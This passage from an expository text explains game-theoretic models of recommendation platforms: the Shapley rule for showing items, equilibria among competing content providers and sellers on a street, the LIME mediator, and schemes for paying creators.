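2. It finds all the items whose satisfaction level is at least that number.
3. It picks one of these items, with equal odds. If there are none, the user sees only the app's ordinary content.

Suppose three items have satisfaction levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the number is below 0.3, all three qualify, which gives each a probability of 0.1. If it is between 0.3 and 0.5, the better two qualify and gain another 0.1 each. Between 0.5 and 0.7, only the best item qualifies, and it gains 0.2. The three items therefore reach the user with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and he sees none of them with probability 0.3. With $N$ items in ascending order of satisfaction, $\sigma_1 \le \dots \le \sigma_N$,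 and $\sigma_0 = 0$, the probability for item $i$ is

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{\sigma_j - \sigma_{j-1}}{N-j+1}.$$

These probabilities are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide what a group achieves together. An item's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the user's best available satisfaction when the items arrive in random order. The item with satisfaction 0.3 raises it only if it arrives first, which happens a third of the time, so its Shapley value is 0.1.

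The rule meets the four fairness conditions. It also gives a potential function. For any given random number, the rule splits the user evenly among the qualifying items, just as users with a limited reach split evenly among the sellers they can reach. If $c_u(y)$ items give user $u$ a satisfaction of at least $y$, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_u \int_0^1 \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{c_u(y)}\right) dy.$$

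In the game with three topics, two providers on different topics now earn 1.0 each, and two on the same topic earn 0.6 each. The potential is 2.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Any choice of two different topics is therefore a pure equilibrium.

The probability that the Shapley rule shows the user any item equals the user's satisfaction with their favourite, which is 0.7 in the example above. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz call this property efficiency and prove that the Shapley rule is the only one that combines it with fairness and stability. A rule can be fair and efficient without being stable. For example, if a platform showed the favourite with probability 0.7 and otherwise showed nothing, the providers in the game with three topics would cycle again.

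One of the games in their proof has a pure equilibrium, although the proof requires it to have none. A different game repairs the proof for two items. In that game, the first provider chooses X or Y, and the second chooses P or Q.

| User | First provider's item | Second provider's item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X: 0.4 | P: 0.8 |
| 2 | X: 0.8 | Q: 0.4 |
| 3 | Y: 0.8 | P: 0.4 |
| 4 | Y: 0.4 | Q: 0.8 |

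Whatever items they choose, the providers compete for exactly one user. Let $w$ be the probability that this user sees the weaker item. The provider with the weaker item also earns 0.8 from a user it has to itself, for a total of $0.8 + w$. The other provider earns $0.8 - w$ from the contested user and 0.4 from a user of its own. Either provider can swap these roles by changing its item, so the one earning less always gains by changing unless the two payoffs are equal. They are equal only if $w = 0.2$, the value given by the Shapley rule.

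### What the Shapley rule costs users

In any equilibrium, competition among the providers reduces the number of items that users see by at most a factor of $2 - 1/N$ relative to the best placement.

There is no such limit for users' satisfaction. If the only item available would give a user a satisfaction of 0.1, a platform using the Shapley rule shows it a tenth of the time, so the user's expected satisfaction is 0.01. A platform that always showed the item would give the user 0.1. In the game with three topics, users get a total of 1.36 at equilibrium, compared with 2.0 if each saw their favourite item.

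The closest-item rule can be just as bad, for a different reason. Suppose a single provider can offer a user an item with satisfaction 1 or an item with satisfaction 0.01. The platform will show whichever item the provider offers, so the provider has no reason to choose the better one. The Shapley rule rewards quality, which sometimes outweighs the satisfaction lost when the platform shows nothing. In an example from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, one provider has a fixed item and the other can choose between two. Under the closest-item rule, the second provider picks the item that narrowly wins two of the three users, and the users' total satisfaction is 2.0. Under the Shapley rule, it picks the item that all three like, and the total is 2.145.

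All these figures assume that an empty slot is worth nothing to the user. If the items are advertisements that interrupt an app, the user may prefer an empty slot to any of them. When an empty slot is worth 1, the users' best outcome is at most four times as good as any equilibrium under the Shapley rule, and numerical calculations put the factor at 1.76. Under the closest-item rule, the factor still has no upper limit.

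### The same rule on a street

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Shapley Facility Location Games*, had already used this rule to describe how people choose for themselves. A user sets a random standard and picks at random among the facilities that meet it. This is based on the psychological idea of satisficing, which means looking for something good enough instead of the best.

If a user's satisfaction is 1 minus the distance to the facility, a user who requires satisfaction of at least 0.7 will travel no farther than 0.3. The rule then describes users who have random maximum travel distances and split evenly among the sellers within range. A pure equilibrium exists for any number of sellers and any distribution of users, both on a street and in the plane.

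With two sellers and evenly spread users, the only equilibrium is at 3/8 and 5/8. Moving slightly towards a user raises a seller's chance of getting that user twice as much when she is the closer seller as when her rival is. The left seller therefore chooses the point with equal numbers of users on each side, counting users closer to her rival as half. The left half of the street counts as 1/2 and the right half as 1/4, for a total of 3/4, so she stands at 3/8. The sellers serve 84.4 per cent of users at these locations, compared with 87.5 per cent at the quarter points, where a planner would put them.

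Games in which users split evenly among the sellers in reach are a special case of this model. Satisfaction is 1 within a seller's reach and 0 beyond it, so every standard admits the same sellers. The price of anarchy is at most $2 - 1/n$ even if sellers have different reaches. Games in which users go to the nearest seller in reach are not a special case, because a small difference in distance can change where those users go.

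### Departing from the nearest facility only when players deviate

In *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games*, Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues (2018) require the platform, which they call a mediator, to send every user to some facility, because a search engine that often returned nothing would lose its users. Their main case is the street with evenly spread users. For any fixed placement, the nearest-facility rule gives the lowest possible social cost. But the choice of rule also affects where sellers locate, so a rule that sends some users to farther facilities for some placements can lead to an equilibrium with lower social cost.

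The simplest way to use this is to dictate. The mediator assigns the sellers the planner's locations and sends users only to those who obey, or to sellers at random if nobody does. The planner's placement is then the only equilibrium. But if one seller obeys and the others miss their spots by a metre, everyone has to walk to the one who obeyed. To measure this risk, Ben-Porat and colleagues define the intervention cost of a mediator $M$ as the most it can add to the social cost, over all placements $s$:

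$$I_n(M) = \sup_s \big\{ SC(M,s) - SC(\text{nearest},s) \big\}.$$

The Limited Intervention Mediator (LIME) intervenes less. The planner's $n$ spots divide the street into gaps between neighbouring spots and two end stretches. Users in the end stretches go to the nearest facility. A user in a gap goes to the nearest facility outside that gap, and a facility on a planner's spot counts as outside. If all the outside facilities are on one side of him, then with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ LIME instead sends him to a random facility. If every facility is inside his gap, he goes to the nearest one.

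When three sellers stand at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, no facility is inside a gap, so everyone goes to the nearest. Under the nearest-facility rule, the left seller would move to 0.49 and raise her share from 0.333 to 0.495. If she made that move under LIME, the users between 1/6 and 1/2 would go to the seller at 1/2 instead. She would keep only the users in the first sixth of the street, plus a few whom LIME sends at random. She could also join the middle seller at 1/2. The two would serve two thirds of the users and get a third each, the same share she has now, but LIME would send a few of those users to the third seller at random, so she would lose slightly.

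Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that with three or more sellers, the only pure equilibrium under LIME is the planner's placement, which has the minimum social cost, $1/(4n)$.

They also prove that LIME's intervention cost is between $(2n-4)/n^2$ and $(2n-3.5)/n^2$. With ten sellers on a one-kilometre street, that is 160 to 165 metres per user, compared with at least 427 metres for the dictator. The lower bound comes from placing five sellers just to the right of the 50-metre mark and five just to the left of the 950-metre mark. Users between 50 and 150 metres have five sellers close by, but LIME sends them to the other end of the street, and it does the same to users between 850 and 950 metres. Together these users are a fifth of the total, and they walk 800 metres farther than necessary.

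The possible harm falls roughly as $2/n$, but the equilibrium walk, which is 25 metres here, shrinks at the same rate. With many sellers, the possible harm is therefore about eight times the equilibrium walk. Whether LIME is worth using depends on how reliably sellers find the equilibrium, and the laboratory results with four sellers on the classic street give little reason for confidence.

LIME only partly works for two sellers. It is an equilibrium for them to take different quarter points, but also for both to take the same one. Any neutral mediator, meaning one that swaps two sellers' shares when they swap locations, has the same problem. Suppose the sellers are in equilibrium at different locations $x$ and $y$. Each could get half by copying the other, so each must already have exactly half. If both were at $y$ and one could gain by moving to some other point, then the seller at $x$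 could also gain by moving to that point. So both sellers at $y$ is an equilibrium too.

Ben-Porat and colleagues design a second mediator for unevenly spread users. In its only equilibrium, the sellers are at evenly spaced quantiles of the user distribution. With ten sellers, the first has 5 per cent of the users to her left, the second 15 per cent, and so on. This result holds for any continuous density, including many for which the nearest-facility rule gives no pure equilibrium. But even in equilibrium, the mediator sends a user between two neighbouring sellers to either one with equal probability. If users are evenly spread, the social cost with ten sellers is therefore 0.0475, nearly twice the minimum of 0.025.

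### Lists of items and payments to creators

Platforms often show each user several items, but if they rank items strictly by closeness, a small change in an item can still change its producer's payoff abruptly. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) proves that its game between content producers has no pure equilibrium for any set of users, although a mixed one always exists. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) finds that whether equilibria exist depends heavily on how much randomness the platform adds to its choices, which corresponds to $\mu$ in the logit rule.

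*The Search for Stability* (2023) shows that linear ranking rules always give a potential game among publishers who adapt their documents to a search engine. Such a rule must be almost flat when there are many publishers, so a more relevant document gains little. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) gives a method for designing rules that diversify search results and still guarantee an equilibrium.

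Limiting how many items a platform uses can matter as much as how it ranks them. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) studies systems that write an answer from publishers' documents and credit each publisher by a linear formula. If the system uses all the documents, a pure equilibrium exists, and publishers who keep making profitable moves get arbitrarily close to one. If it uses only the $k$ closest, the game has no potential function, and whether these moves still converge is an open question.

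A stable outcome can still serve users badly if the platform misjudges their tastes. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform ranks content by closeness to its estimate of a user's taste. In any pure equilibrium, every item on the user's list matches that estimate exactly. All the items therefore miss the user's real taste by the same amount, and a longer list doesn't include anything closer to it.

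A platform can also keep the closest-item rule and change how it pays creators. Yao and colleagues show that if creators earn in proportion to users' satisfaction, the price of anarchy is below 2, however many items each user sees. If creators earn per view and each user sees one item, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

A second paper by Yao, Li and colleagues, *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023), shows that welfare can fall short of the best possible under any payment scheme that rewards better matches and never cuts total pay when an item improves. Its example is close to the one in which all the video producers choose the popular topic. Suppose there are ten creators, 11 users who like the popular topic, and nine users who each like a different other topic. If each user sees one item and creators earn per view, those nine users get nothing they like. The loss is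 smaller when users see longer lists, but with many creators it is at least about $1/(K+1)$ of the best possible welfare, where $K$ is the length of the list.

Their alternative pays each creator according to how far its item is ahead of the items ranked below it. If each user sees one item, the top creator earns its lead over the runner-up, which is also what Vetta's providers earn from their prices. In the example, two creators on the popular topic would earn nothing, so each takes a different topic and all 20 users get what they want. For longer lists, weights can be chosen so that each creator is still paid what its item adds to welfare. Welfare is then a potential function, so the placement with the highest welfare is always an equilibrium. There may be other equilibria, but if content costs nothing to produce, Vetta's bound of 2 applies to them too. The Shapley rule belongs to the same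 family of schemes, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
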